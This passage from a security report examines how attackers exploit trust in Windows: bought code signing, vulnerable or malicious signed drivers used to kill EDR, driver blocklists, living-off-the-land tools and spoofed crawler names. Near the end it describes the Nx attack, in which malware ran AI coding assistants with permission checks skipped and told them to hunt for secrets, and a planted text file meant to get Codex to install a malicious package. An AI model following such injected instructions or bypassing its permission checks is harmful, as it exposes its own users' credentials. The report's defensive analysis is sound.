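Fox Tempest charged much more. Microsoft lists prices of $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, while Infosecurity Magazine gives the top price as $9,500. The more than tenfold price difference since 2017 can't be attributed to tougher checks, because the products are too different to compare. The older vendors sold a whole certificate, usually valid for at least a year. Fox Tempest sold access to signing, and the published prices don't show how many files or days a payment covered. Its customers also included ransomware groups, which can afford to pay more than someone spreading adware.

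Customers who paid for a higher tier got a better place in the queue. The queue suggests that Fox Tempest could not sign files as fast as customers wanted, perhaps because Microsoft kept closing its accounts. Fox Tempest could also have been short of staff, or it could have invented the queue to charge more.

The prices that CAs charge honest customers are no better as a guide, and an expensive CA is not necessarily a strict one. Zhao and colleagues compared the price of an ordinary one-year certificate at each of the ten largest CAs with the number of abused certificates it had issued, and found no significant relation (p = 0.262). If price and abuse were unrelated, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 26% of the time. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with only ten CAs a standard correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant.

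We can't tell from these figures how many criminals gave up because a certificate cost too much or was too hard to get, but many others paid. Microsoft says that Fox Tempest's business brought in millions of dollars, and at its listed prices even $2 million would mean about 220 to 400 sales. The operators could spread the cost of each false identity over many customers, and a customer like Vanilla Tempest could use one signed installer against everyone who clicked on its advertisements. Stricter checks made identity fraud a job for specialists, but other criminals could pay those specialists instead of passing the checks themselves.

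## Why do genuine signed drivers keep being used to switch off security software?

Attackers can download plenty of signed files with exploitable flaws for free, so they do not have to steal a key or deceive a certificate authority to get one. Drivers are the most useful of these files because they have high privileges. An intruder who has already taken over a computer can install a genuine driver from a well-known company, exploit a flaw in it, and use the driver's privileges to shut down the security software. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver".

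### Why a flawed driver passes the check

Windows runs ordinary programs in a restricted layer called user mode. Drivers usually run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code has complete access to the machine. According to *Old certificate, new signature*, a 2023 study by Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, malicious drivers can easily evade security software and would be extremely hard to defend against without signature checks. Microsoft has therefore required drivers to be signed since the 64-bit version of Windows Vista.

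New drivers now face stricter checks than other software. Microsoft explained in 2021 that the publisher must prove its identity with an extended-validation certificate, and the driver must pass compatibility tests and a malware scan. Microsoft itself then signs the driver.

These checks can establish that a driver comes from a real company, works with Windows and contains no malware that the scanner recognises, but they cannot rule out programming mistakes. In *Exploiting Vulnerable Drivers*, ericlaw, a blogger who works on Microsoft Defender, notes that drivers have bugs like any other code, and that some of them let an attacker make the driver do things its author never intended. The manufacturer can release a corrected version, but the old version normally keeps its valid signature, so the attacker brings a copy of it to the target computer.

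Intruders can use this technique only after breaking into a computer, because installing the driver requires administrator rights. Many security products protect themselves even against administrators, so an intruder with those rights may still need the driver to stop the antivirus program.

### What ransomware groups gain

ESET's *EDR killers explained*, published in March 2026, is the best recent survey of "EDR killers", which are tools built to disable endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR software monitors computers for signs of an intrusion. ESET was tracking almost 90 EDR killers that criminals had used in real attacks. Of these, 54 exploited vulnerable signed drivers, using 35 different drivers in total. Another seven were scripts that misused Windows' own administrative commands, and 15 were freely available utilities, mainly ones designed to remove malware from the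 kernel. ESET did not give a number for the remaining dozen or so, but it described a growing class of tools that block or freeze security software without touching the kernel.

About 60% of the tools therefore used vulnerable drivers. The share of attacks may be different, because ESET counted each tool once, however many victims criminals had used it against. The survey also relies on what ESET could see through its own products and investigations.

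Ransomware has to change a very large number of files quickly, which is hard to hide from a security product. Switching off the product just before encryption starts is easier than disguising the encryption program, because criminals would have to retest the disguise for every new version. They can then keep the encryption program simple and use the same shutdown tool with different ransomware.

Using signed drivers also suits the way ransomware gangs are organised. Many consist of operators, who write the encryption program, and affiliates, who rent it and break into victims' networks. ESET found that affiliates normally choose their own EDR killers. Some lack the skill to write one, but they don't need it. ESET knew of no published code behind 24 of the 54 driver-based tools, which suggests that the developers of the other 30 adapted code that researchers or hobbyists had put online. Criminals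 also sell finished tools, and publicly known prices range from hundreds to thousands of dollars. Fox Tempest's customers paid at least $5,000 to have malware signed, whereas a vulnerable driver is already signed.

Some of the most convenient drivers for attackers come from security companies. An antivirus product must be able to stop malware that resists, and an attacker who gains control of a driver with that ability can use it to stop a rival antivirus product too. At least five of the 11 vulnerable drivers covered by ESET's list of sample files came from antivirus or similar products.

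Attackers can also replace a driver when defenders start blocking it. ESET found one driver, from Baidu's antivirus product, in five separate tools. The developers of a commercial tool switched from one driver to another and changed little else. The ransomware gang Warlock has used at least nine drivers. In recent attacks, it has sometimes tried dozens of EDR killers on the same victim until one worked.

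Nobody has a complete list of the drivers that attackers could use. ESET puts the number of legitimate drivers with vulnerabilities in the thousands, of which ransomware gangs exploit only a small fraction. Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling BYOVD Threats*, looked for unreported vulnerable drivers by observing what drivers did in the kernel while malware was running. Their 8,779 malware samples loaded 773 different signed drivers. Their system flagged 48 of these as suspicious, and after checking them by hand the researchers reported seven previously unknown vulnerable drivers to Microsoft and the manufacturers. All seven came from malware already in circulation.

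### Malicious drivers that Microsoft signed

In the attacks above, the driver's manufacturer meant no harm. Between 2021 and 2023 Microsoft also signed drivers that were malicious from the start, after criminals submitted them through its hardware certification programme.

Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021) describes the first case, which looked minor. Someone had submitted drivers built by a third party and was distributing them to gamers in China to fake a player's location and cheat, and possibly to take over other players' accounts. Microsoft suspended the developer account, found no evidence that anyone had stolen its signing certificate, and promised to refine its partner checks and signing process.

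In the next case, an attempt to submit another malicious driver on 29 September 2022 drew Microsoft's attention to several developer accounts, which it suspended in early October. On 19 October the security companies SentinelOne, Mandiant and Sophos told Microsoft that attackers were using drivers it had already signed. In an advisory that December, Microsoft (2022) said criminals had probably used the drivers to help deploy ransomware. Suspending the accounts prevented further submissions but didn't affect drivers that were already signed, so Microsoft also had to issue Windows updates to block those.

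On 9 February 2023 Sophos reported more malicious signed drivers. Microsoft (2023) again blamed several developer accounts, suspended them and found no breach of its own systems. It had added detections to its antivirus product by 2 March but did not publish the advisory until July. Sophos' *Microsoft revokes malicious drivers in Patch Tuesday culling* explains that some of the drivers loaded before the security software when the computer started, then stopped that software from working. Sophos' own products were among the targets.

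Microsoft's 2022 and 2023 advisories include the same sentence about working on "long-term solutions to address these deceptive practices". Microsoft does not explain in either advisory how the drivers passed the malware scan or whether the developers had used false identities. The compatibility tests were unlikely to catch the drivers, because a driver can sabotage antivirus software and still run reliably on Windows.

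The three statements also don't include the number of malicious drivers Microsoft signed. The security company Group-IB reports that researchers identified more than 250 potentially compromised drivers in 2022, along with about 34 certificates and hardware-programme accounts. That is roughly seven drivers for each certificate or account, but the figures combine Microsoft's failures with those of ordinary certificate authorities. Group-IB thinks the numbers fell after 2022 because security companies were reporting more of the abuse. Some attackers may instead have switched to vulnerable drivers, which don't require an account.

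Microsoft put the malicious drivers reported in 2023 on a revocation list that users cannot turn off or remove. This carried little risk, since no honest customer depended on a driver made for an attack. Drivers with accidental flaws are harder to block because somebody's hardware may need them.

### A blocklist that stopped updating

Microsoft's main defence against flawed drivers is a blocklist of drivers that Windows refuses to load. It began as an optional feature in a 2018 version of Windows 10 and worked only on computers that used certain other protections. In December 2021 Microsoft opened a reporting centre where anyone could submit a suspicious driver. An automated system checks each submission for dangerous abilities, such as giving ordinary programs access to the kernel's memory, and Microsoft's staff investigate the drivers it flags. The company does not pay for these reports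 under its bug bounty programme.

When Microsoft opened the centre, it told customers that it regularly updated the blocklist and sent it out through Windows Update. But in 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that fully patched Windows 10 computers still had a list from December 2019, as The Stack reported in *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years*. Microsoft then rewrote its guidance to say that it updated the list with each major release of Windows, and that customers on older versions would get the current list in a later update.

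Microsoft blamed "a gap in synchronization across OS versions" in a statement to Ars Technica quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Releases New Windows Update to Fix Vulnerable Driver Blocklist Sync Issue*. In other words, new versions of Windows came with a new blocklist, but existing installations kept their old one. Microsoft's *The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* (2022) announced an update that fixed this by giving older versions the same blocklist as Windows 11.

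By then the list on Windows 10 was 34 months out of date. Even if a researcher had reported a driver on the day the reporting centre opened, and Microsoft had added it to the blocklist immediately, those computers would not have received the entry for ten months. Administrators could install a newer list by hand, but had no obvious reason to, because the protection was switched on, Windows Update was working, and Microsoft's documentation gave the impression that Windows Update kept the list current. Dormann discovered the problem by checking whether the computers blocked the drivers they were supposed to.

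Microsoft's blocklist of vulnerable drivers has been on by default since the 2022 version of Windows 11. Microsoft says it typically updates the list only once or twice a year, although by late 2025 customers could also get the latest version as an optional update. It also leaves some known vulnerable drivers off the list that most computers receive, to avoid breaking people's devices while manufacturers move their customers to a corrected version. Administrators can download a fuller list, but Microsoft tells them to test it first because blocking a driver can stop hardware from working and occasionally crash the computer.

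An update in April 2026 showed why Microsoft is cautious about blocking drivers. According to its *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026), the update blocked a driver used by several backup programs, and customers who depended on it could no longer open their backup images as virtual drives. The programs could still make new backups, but browsing or restoring from old ones might fail. The driver's flaw had received its public catalogue number in 2023. Microsoft can be criticised for waiting more than two years, but some customers were still using the vulnerable version when the block arrived, and a company hit by ransomware needs to be able to open its backups.

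### The exception for old signatures

Microsoft announced in 2015 that all new Windows 10 drivers would need its signature. It delayed enforcing the rule for more than a year, citing technical problems and an industry that was not ready. When Microsoft (2016) began enforcing it, the rule applied only to fresh installations of Windows 10 with Secure Boot switched on. Computers upgraded from an earlier version were exempt, as were drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015 by an authority that Microsoft had approved for drivers.

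The last exemption depended on the age of the certificate, not the driver. An attacker with an old key, such as one of those leaked from NVIDIA, could write a new driver and make it appear to qualify.

Cisco Talos found that attackers had used the exemption to deploy thousands of malicious drivers without submitting them to Microsoft. A single file on the internet contained more than a dozen suitable certificates and their keys. Some came from a 2015 leak at Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Microsoft responded in July 2023 by blocking all the certificates Talos had identified, but left the exemption in place.

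Attackers soon used the exemption for a vulnerable driver too. Check Point's *How hunting for vulnerable drivers unraveled a widespread attack* describes a campaign in which attackers used fake shopping sites and messages to take control of victims' computers. About three quarters of the victims were in China. To disable security software, the attackers used Truesight, a driver from a security product made by Adlice. Microsoft had blocked newer versions of Truesight but not the old version the attackers chose, which had the same flaw and was old enough to qualify for the exemption.

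The attackers also made more than 2,500 slightly different copies of the driver, each with a different hash, so blocking one copy by its hash did not block the others. The changes should have invalidated the signature, but all the copies still passed because of a weakness in how Windows checked signatures. Check Point reported the campaign to Microsoft, which blocked every variant on 17 December 2024.

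By August 2025 attackers were exploiting another driver, from a product called WatchDog Antimalware. Check Point Research's *Chasing the Silver Fox* (2025) attributes the campaign to Silver Fox, a group the company had also linked, with medium-to-high confidence, to the Truesight attacks. Microsoft had signed the new driver, so it did not need an exemption for old signatures. It wasn't on Microsoft's blocklist or the best-known list kept by volunteers, and it worked on fully updated versions of Windows 10 and 11.

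### Blocking bad drivers or allowing only good ones

The alternative to a blocklist is a strict allowlist, which would also stop flawed drivers that no one has reported yet. Microsoft recommends an allowlist wherever it is practical.

In April 2026 Microsoft moved Windows some way in that direction. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) of Microsoft announced that Windows would no longer automatically trust drivers from the old "cross-signed" programme, in which outside certificate authorities had issued certificates for drivers since the early 2000s. Waxman admitted that the authorities' checks on publishers had varied and that the programme gave no assurance that the drivers were secure. Publishers also had to protect their own keys, which led to thefts. Microsoft had retired the programme in 2021 and all its certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted many of the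 drivers.

Under the new policy, Windows loads drivers that have passed Microsoft's certification programme, plus reputable older drivers on a separate list. Microsoft compiled the list partly from two years of data on which drivers people were using. The policy covers recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, but not Windows 10.

Before Windows starts blocking the other drivers, it monitors the computer for at least 100 hours of use and three restarts, or two on a server. If the computer loads a driver that the policy would block, Windows allows it and starts counting again from zero. Someone who uses an old printer every week may never notice the change. But their computer remains open to every other driver the policy was supposed to keep out, because Windows cannot make an exception for the printer alone.

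A seldom-used device has the opposite problem. One hundred hours is about two and a half working weeks, so the Windows trial could end before anyone uses a scanner that the office needs once a quarter. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* warns that blocking a driver can leave a printer, network adapter or graphics card unrecognised, or stop a program from starting. The owner can look for a newer driver or ask the manufacturer for one. If the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the product, the owner can only replace the hardware or switch off the whole policy. Large organisations that control the startup keys on their own computers can also approve additional drivers.

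The new policy closes most of the old exemption, but it would not have stopped the WatchDog driver, which Microsoft had signed. Microsoft has to write one policy for everyone, so it can't approve only the drivers that a particular computer needs. An organisation can be much stricter because it knows what hardware and software it uses. It has no reason to allow a driver from an antivirus product it has never bought.

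The table compares how the three approaches would have handled the cases above. The answers follow from how each rule works, assuming it is fully in force.

| Case | Block known-bad drivers | Allow Microsoft-signed drivers and approved older ones | Allow only drivers the organisation has individually approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New malware signed with leaked old keys | Only after Microsoft blocked the certificates | Stopped | Stopped |
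| Old version of Truesight | Only after 17 December 2024 | Stopped, unless Microsoft had approved it | Stopped, unless the organisation had approved that version |
| Malicious drivers signed by Microsoft | Only after someone identified them | Not stopped | Stopped |
| WatchDog driver | Not stopped while the flaw was unknown | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the organisation used that product |

The individual list does best in every row, but only if the organisation approves drivers one by one. If it saves time by approving everything Microsoft has signed, it gets the same results as the middle column. The list also needs the same upkeep as any strict allowlist, which home users and small businesses are unlikely to manage. For them, the blocklist and Microsoft's new policy work better together than either alone, because the policy deals with old signatures and the blocklist can block a Microsoft-signed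 driver once someone reports it.

How much disruption a block causes also depends partly on when it takes effect. Microsoft Defender has an optional rule that prevents programs from saving a known vulnerable driver to the disk. ericlaw notes that this causes fewer compatibility problems, because a customer installing a new device finds out immediately that the driver is unacceptable. If Windows waits until the driver loads, a device that has worked for years can suddenly fail. But the rule doesn't stop vulnerable drivers that are already on the computer from loading.

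Even a perfect list of drivers would take effect late in an attack. ESET notes that by the time criminals try to install a driver, they usually have extensive control of the computer and are about to start encrypting files. If the driver fails to load, they will try another tool. Strict control of drivers would stop most of the tools in ESET's survey, including many of the free utilities, which need their own drivers, but it would not stop scripts that use Windows' own commands or tools that silence security software without a driver.

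## What happens when the attacker uses only trusted tools?

The scripts in ESET's survey need no driver because they run programs that come with Windows. Microsoft wrote and signed these programs, and administrators use them every day to change settings, copy files and manage other computers. Security researchers say an intruder is "living off the land" when, instead of malware, they use legitimate tools already present or trusted on a machine.

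Identity checks don't detect this kind of attack, because the program really is what it appears to be. If the intruder has logged in with a stolen password, the user account is genuine too. The activity differs from legitimate use only in its purpose. For example, an intruder might copy the database of staff passwords to crack them elsewhere, using the same tool an administrator might use to back it up.

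The LOLBAS Project, a public catalogue of tools that attackers misuse, credits the phrase "living off the land" to Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber, who spoke at the US security conference DerbyCon in September 2013. Their audience was penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their networks. According to the abstract of their talk, *Living Off the Land*, allowlisting and antivirus products "are all looking for your tools", so the easiest way to hide was to use Microsoft's. Cisco Talos' *Hunting for LoLBins* gives an earlier example of the practice, from the mid-1980s, that used a program supplied with DOS, the predecessor of Windows.

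### How much malware does this?

*Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) was the first large-scale measurement of the technique in Windows malware. Researchers from Oxford University and Cisco collected 31.8 million files, nearly all of them malicious. They obtained reports on about 16 million of these from VirusTotal, which runs files on an isolated test computer and records what they do. The researchers counted a file if its report showed at least one launch of a trusted tool, either one built into Windows or a signed administrative program from elsewhere, excluding launches that the test system itself had caused.

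On average, 9.41% of common malware used a trusted tool, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across collections. Among malware linked to state-sponsored and similarly advanced groups, the share was 26.26%. This second sample was much smaller, with fewer than 7,700 behaviour reports, and the researchers gathered it from published investigations, so it over-represents campaigns that investigators chose to write about. Both percentages could be too low, because some malware does nothing when it detects a test computer.

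Less than 2% of the recorded use relied on an unintended side effect of a tool. The rest relied on ordinary functions, such as scheduling a task or changing a setting. Microsoft therefore could not solve the problem by fixing flaws, as a manufacturer can with a vulnerable driver.

Harmless programs also launch these tools, though less often, at 2.05% in the same study. That is enough to make a rule that flags every program that launches a trusted tool useless. The company from the beginning of this report has one million harmless files and 100 malicious ones. With this rule, its antivirus program would raise about 20,500 false alarms and catch nine pieces of malware.

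A rule about particular uses of the tools would do better. Malware was more likely than harmless software to use them to explore the computer or to set itself to start again later. But the most common use in both groups was to get a trusted tool to run other code.

Barr-Smith and colleagues tested ten popular antivirus products against attacks that used six trusted tools, one at a time, to start a small program that gave an outsider control of the computer. The products stopped four of the 60 attacks. The researchers sent the details to all the vendors and repeated the tests nine months later. This time the products stopped 25 attacks, but three products accounted for 18 of those, and two still stopped none.

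The improvement was smaller than it looks, because 19 of the 25 blocked attacks succeeded when the researchers altered the program they were launching but gave the trusted tool the same instructions. Most of the vendors' new rules had evidently matched the researchers' test program, not the misuse of the tool. Some vendors explained that a rule against the misuse would raise too many false alarms.

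These were consumer products, and they are now more than five years old, so the detection rates are weak evidence of what a large company's software would catch today. The study also covers only what malicious programs do by themselves. The researchers could not measure intruders who log in and type commands, and those intruders need much less malware.

### Volt Typhoon

The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory with other US agencies and partners in four countries, describes break-ins at organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of them, the agencies found signs that the group had kept access for at least five years.

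The group studies a target's staff, network and working habits before it breaks in. It usually enters through a flaw in a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall or router. Once inside, it obtains an administrator's password and logs in as that administrator. It explores the network with Windows' own tools and copies the database of staff passwords.

After that, the group does very little except return from time to time for a new copy of the passwords, so that it keeps its access when people change them. At one victim, it probably took the password database from three servers over four years. Spies would normally steal documents, but this group mostly did not. The agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war. In one case, it had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

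Volt Typhoon did not use only trusted tools. A fact sheet on the website of IC3, the FBI's cybercrime reporting centre, says the group does not rely on malware to maintain access, but the advisory says only that it "rarely" uses malware after breaking in. In individual cases, the agencies found a well-known password-stealing program and disguised copies of a remote-connection tool. An ordinary security product might have caught either, but it would have had few such chances in five years.

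The technique alone can't explain why the intrusions lasted so long. Some victims were small organisations with little security that might have missed a noisier intruder too, and the group also deleted selected logs. But the agencies' own testers report similar results. CISA's "red teams", who break into networks to test them, often use publicly known versions of these techniques, and the defenders rarely notice.

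### What the recent figures count

Security companies now publish very high percentages for this kind of attack, but they count different things.

Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender reported in The Hacker News (2025) that the company had analysed 700,000 incidents and found trusted tools in 84% of the attacks it rated as high severity. He does not say how many attacks had that rating. Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) prints the two figures side by side, so readers could easily think the 84% covers all 700,000 incidents. The 84% also includes attacks that used ordinary malware along with one trusted tool. Bitdefender did the research to support a product that restricts these tools, so it had a commercial interest in a high number.

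CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020 (CrowdStrike infographic). Malware-free intrusion is a broader category than living off the land, because it includes intruders who log in to a cloud service with a stolen password and never use a Windows tool. Some of the increase probably reflects companies moving their data to cloud services.

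Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases that the company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. In 66% of them, the intruders moved around the network with remote desktop, the Windows feature for operating one computer from another. Sophos also counted 19% more misused Microsoft tools than in the previous year, but its caseload has been growing, and more investigations tend to turn up more tools. The 15 most common tools appeared in nearly the same order as before, so the attackers' habits seem to have changed little.

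| Source | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Barr-Smith and colleagues | 9.41% | Common malware files that launched a trusted tool by themselves |
| Bitdefender | 84% | High-severity incidents in which a trusted tool played any part |
| CrowdStrike | 82% | Detections without malware, including stolen logins and cloud services |
| Sophos | 66% | Response cases in which intruders used remote desktop inside the network |

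The first figure is compatible with the others. A break-in can involve dozens of actions by a person at a keyboard, and the whole incident counts if just one of them uses a trusted tool. None of the four shares measures how many attacks used only trusted tools.

### Watching how people use the tools

If defenders can't judge a program by its identity, they have to look at who is running it, where, and what for. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living off the Land Techniques* (2024), published at the same time as the Volt Typhoon advisory and by the same agencies, gives advice on this. It begins with how administrators often mistakenly assume that a tool is safe for everyone because it is legitimate and signed, and so allow it across the whole organisation. CISA's red teams often find that ordinary office workers can run powerful administrative tools they don't need.

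The agencies recommend several measures, which they expect organisations to combine:

- Remove software that a particular computer does not need. Choose a small set of administrative tools for the network, and block or raise an alert on all others.
- Restrict who can run the remaining tools, with an allowlist for each job role. Administrators should do their administrative work only from dedicated, well-protected computers.
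- Record in detail what people do with the tools. Keep the records in a central place where an intruder cannot alter or delete them.
- Build a baseline, meaning a description of normal behaviour for each account, tool and computer, and investigate departures from it. The baseline might show, for example, that one tool only ever runs under one account with one set of instructions.

Removing a tool works best when few honest users need it. Sophos advises companies to block the programming language Python on computers whose users are not software developers, because a popular set of attack tools can't run without it. Bitdefender also found a few Windows tools that attackers use but administrators rarely do. But PowerShell, which both attackers and administrators use to automate tasks in Windows, was active on 73% of the computers in Bitdefender's data. Bitdefender had expected to find it mainly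 on administrators' machines, but many ordinary applications run it in the background and would break if a company removed it.

Logs cost money to keep, and some software suppliers charge extra for detailed ones. Missing logs were the second most common problem in Sophos' cases, after the lack of a second login step. Some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. A company with such a firewall could not reconstruct an intrusion that began five years ago.

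False alarms are the main drawback of comparing behaviour with a baseline. Administrators do unusual things whenever something breaks. Automated accounts and the scanners that check a network for flaws perform suspicious-looking actions all day, and the agencies warn that these can overwhelm analysts with alerts. They have seen organisations receive unmanageable numbers of alerts because nobody had adjusted the detection software. *Living off the Land*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), recommends testing a new rule on stored records before switching it on, so that analysts can learn how often the pattern occurs in legitimate work.

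Defenders are tempted to silence the alarms with an exception. CISA's red teams repeatedly found that organizations had made very broad exceptions for one remote-administration tool because administrators used it so often. Intruders could use the tool to move from computer to computer without setting off an alert. Makers of security products sometimes also assume that such tools are safe, and customers ask for settings that allow them because they fear the product will block their own staff.

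A baseline also works better against some attackers than others. In Sophos' cases, criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week, so the criminals' preference for those hours is weaker than it sounds. But most honest administrators are at home then, so an alert on late activity will produce fairly few false alarms. By contrast, the agencies think Volt Typhoon sometimes avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours because this might have triggered an alert. An intruder who knows how the staff behave can imitate them. And if the intruder is already in the network when the company starts recording normal behaviour, the baseline will include the intruder's activity.

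The agencies write that there is "no foolproof solution" to the problem. They don't estimate how much their measures reduce it.

### AI assistants on the victim's own machine

Since 2025 attackers have been able to misuse a new kind of trusted tool, the AI assistant that can read files and run commands on a software developer's computer. Many developers have already installed one, logged in and given it access to their work.

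On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular package of tools for building software. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that they remained available for just over five hours. The malware looked for command-line AI assistants based on Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant in a mode that skips the permission checks users normally see, and sent it a written request to search the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted what it had collected publicly on the victim's own account on GitHub, a site that developers use constantly. Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way.

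In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, a researcher describes this as a clear evolution of living off the land. That description fits the assistant's part, but the attack as a whole relied on malware that the victims had unknowingly installed.

The assistants did not always carry out the attackers' instructions. Wiz's *Nx package supply chain compromise delivers data stealing malware*, an incident record from a cloud security company, counts hundreds of successes but notes that the AI providers' safeguards sometimes intervened. Deepwatch, another security company, also reports refusals. According to figures that *The s1ngularity npm Attack*, a 2025 blog post, attributes to Wiz, about half of the affected computers had at least one assistant, and theft through the assistants succeeded under 25% of the time. The post attributes the failures to the safeguards, but some assistants may also have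 failed for more ordinary reasons, such as an expired login.

An ordinary administrative tool carries out any instruction the user has the right to give. An AI assistant can refuse an instruction because of its content, which signatures and allowlists don't check. This check was unreliable, since the same request succeeded on many computers and the attackers had rewritten it at least twice. A refusal didn't save the victim either, because the malware also collected passwords and keys, including keys to victims' AI accounts, without the assistant's help. Stricter identity checks by the AI companies would not have stopped the requests themselves, because they came from real customers' accounts on those customers' own computers.

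It is hard to tell how common this has become. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, using malicious requests to make them produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. That total may include victims of the Nx attack. Sophos' responders, however, could confirm only one use of generative AI by an attacker that year, a faked video. Most of Sophos' cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which may have had few developers with AI assistants.

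An attacker may not even need malware to pass on the request. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news summary on anoni.net, describes a case that the security company Forever Security published on 22 October 2026. Someone had planted a text file in a downloads folder, with instructions meant to get Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to install a malicious package. An antivirus program looking for harmful code would have found none, because the file contained only text.

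## How have fake scanners and standing exclusions let attackers through?

Some attackers pretend to be something trusted instead of misusing a genuine tool such as PowerShell or an AI assistant. This works wherever nobody checks the claim.

### Visitors that skip the checks

Websites try to keep out automated visitors (bots) that copy their content, guess passwords or look for flaws, but they also depend on some bots. A site that blocks Googlebot, Google's search crawler, will eventually disappear from Google's search results. Monitoring tools request a page every few minutes to check that a site still works, and if a firewall blocks them, the site's owner gets a false report of an outage. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, keeps a directory of "verified bots" for search engines and monitoring tools, according to its *Bot Attack trends for Jan-Jul 2020* (2020).

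Security teams also need exemptions for their own tests. A vulnerability scanner looks for flaws by behaving much like an attacker, so a firewall that blocks it also stops the company from finding those flaws. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and the mail filter has to let these through so that they reach the staff being tested.

These exemptions are weak when they recognise a visitor by a name that anyone can copy. A program that requests a web page sends its name in a line called the user agent, such as "Googlebot" or, for Anthropic's crawler, "ClaudeBot", but the sender can put anything in that line. Anyone can also copy the sender's name or a hidden label in an email. An exemption tied to such a name covers everybody who knows it, and crawler operators publish theirs so that websites can recognise them. The name is no better as proof than a user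 telling an AI model that they are a defender.

### How many crawlers are fake?

In the summer of 2026, GreyNoise, a company that records scanning across the internet, observed scanners using the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while searching badly configured websites for passwords and keys (*Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers*, 2026). Scanners at the same 824 internet addresses used six of the names, which belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. All four companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 was on any of the lists. The text that the fake ClaudeBot sent to identify itself matched the real crawler's character for character, so websites could not have told them apart by name. Another name, "Google-Extended", was an obvious fake that appeared in 263,849 sessions. Website owners use that label to opt out of AI training, and no Google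 crawler sends it.

GreyNoise saw the requests but doesn't know whether any website answered with a password. The false names may not have helped much. GreyNoise's *At The Edge* (2026) points out that a web server with exposed passwords will give them to anyone who asks for the right file. A false name would matter only where a firewall would have blocked an unknown visitor. A few attackers could also account for much of the fake traffic. In early September, nine machines sent two thirds of the fake Googlebot traffic that GreyNoise saw.

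Most estimates of how common this is come from companies that sell protection against it. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers two weeks of traffic to the company's customers in July 2025, and DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026) covers that company's own customers in early 2026. Search Engine Watch's *Fake Googlebot Activity up 61%* reports an older count by Incapsula, another security company. Two smaller studies come from people with nothing to sell to the websites involved. Duane Forrester, a search consultant, checked the logs of a site he had just launched and published the results in Search Engine Journal as *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) examined 40 days of visits to one institution's 36 websites.

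| Source | Name the visitor gave | Share that looked fake |
|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Journal | Googlebot | 87% of 799 requests |
| Search Engine Journal | Various AI assistants | 82% of 33 requests |
| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages during a conversation | 16.5% |
| HUMAN Security | All 16 AI crawlers studied | 5.7% |
| Search Engine Watch | Googlebot | About 4% |
| DataDome | PerplexityBot, the AI crawler with the highest share | Nearly 2.4% |
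| *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* | Googlebot | 0.4% of 9,103 requests |

The shares of fakes for Googlebot range from 0.4% to 87%, partly because they depend on how often the real crawler visits. Google had little reason to visit Forrester's new site, and the real Googlebot made only 107 requests in two weeks. If it had made 100 times as many, the same 692 fakes would have been about 6% of the total. By contrast, the institution already filtered out impostors using lists of known crawler addresses, so the researchers could count only those that got past the filter.

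HUMAN Security's average also combines crawlers with very different amounts of fake traffic. ChatGPT-User accounted for 1.99 million of the "over 2M" fake requests a day that the company reported across all 16 crawlers. For DuckDuckGo's crawler, it found one fake request for every 772 real ones. Much of the fake traffic seems to have come from businesses copying other businesses' content. One luxury property listing received more than 54,000 fake requests on a single site.

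These figures count attempts and don't show how often a false name got anyone past a check. DataDome came closest to testing this, by sending a fake ChatGPT-User request to 698,214 websites. According to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, 79.7% of the sites let it through and 17.8% stopped it. The company concludes that nearly 80% of websites cannot tell a real AI agent from an impostor, but many websites let in almost any visitor. DataDome does not report sending the same request under an unknown name for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 79.7% had made an exception for ChatGPT.

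These measurements don't cover vulnerability scanners or phishing simulations, so they don't show how often attackers impersonate them. A claim to be a well-meaning scanner can be especially hard to check. Companies and universities regularly scan the whole internet for research, and *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots* (2023) explains that they often keep their addresses private to get accurate results. The researchers had to compile a list of 8,508 such addresses from other sources. A company has an easier task with its own scanner, because it knows the scanner's address and can exempt only that address.

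### Checking the address

A crawler's IP address is much harder to fake than its name, because the website sends its reply to that address. Websites have two common ways to check whether an address belongs to the crawler's operator.

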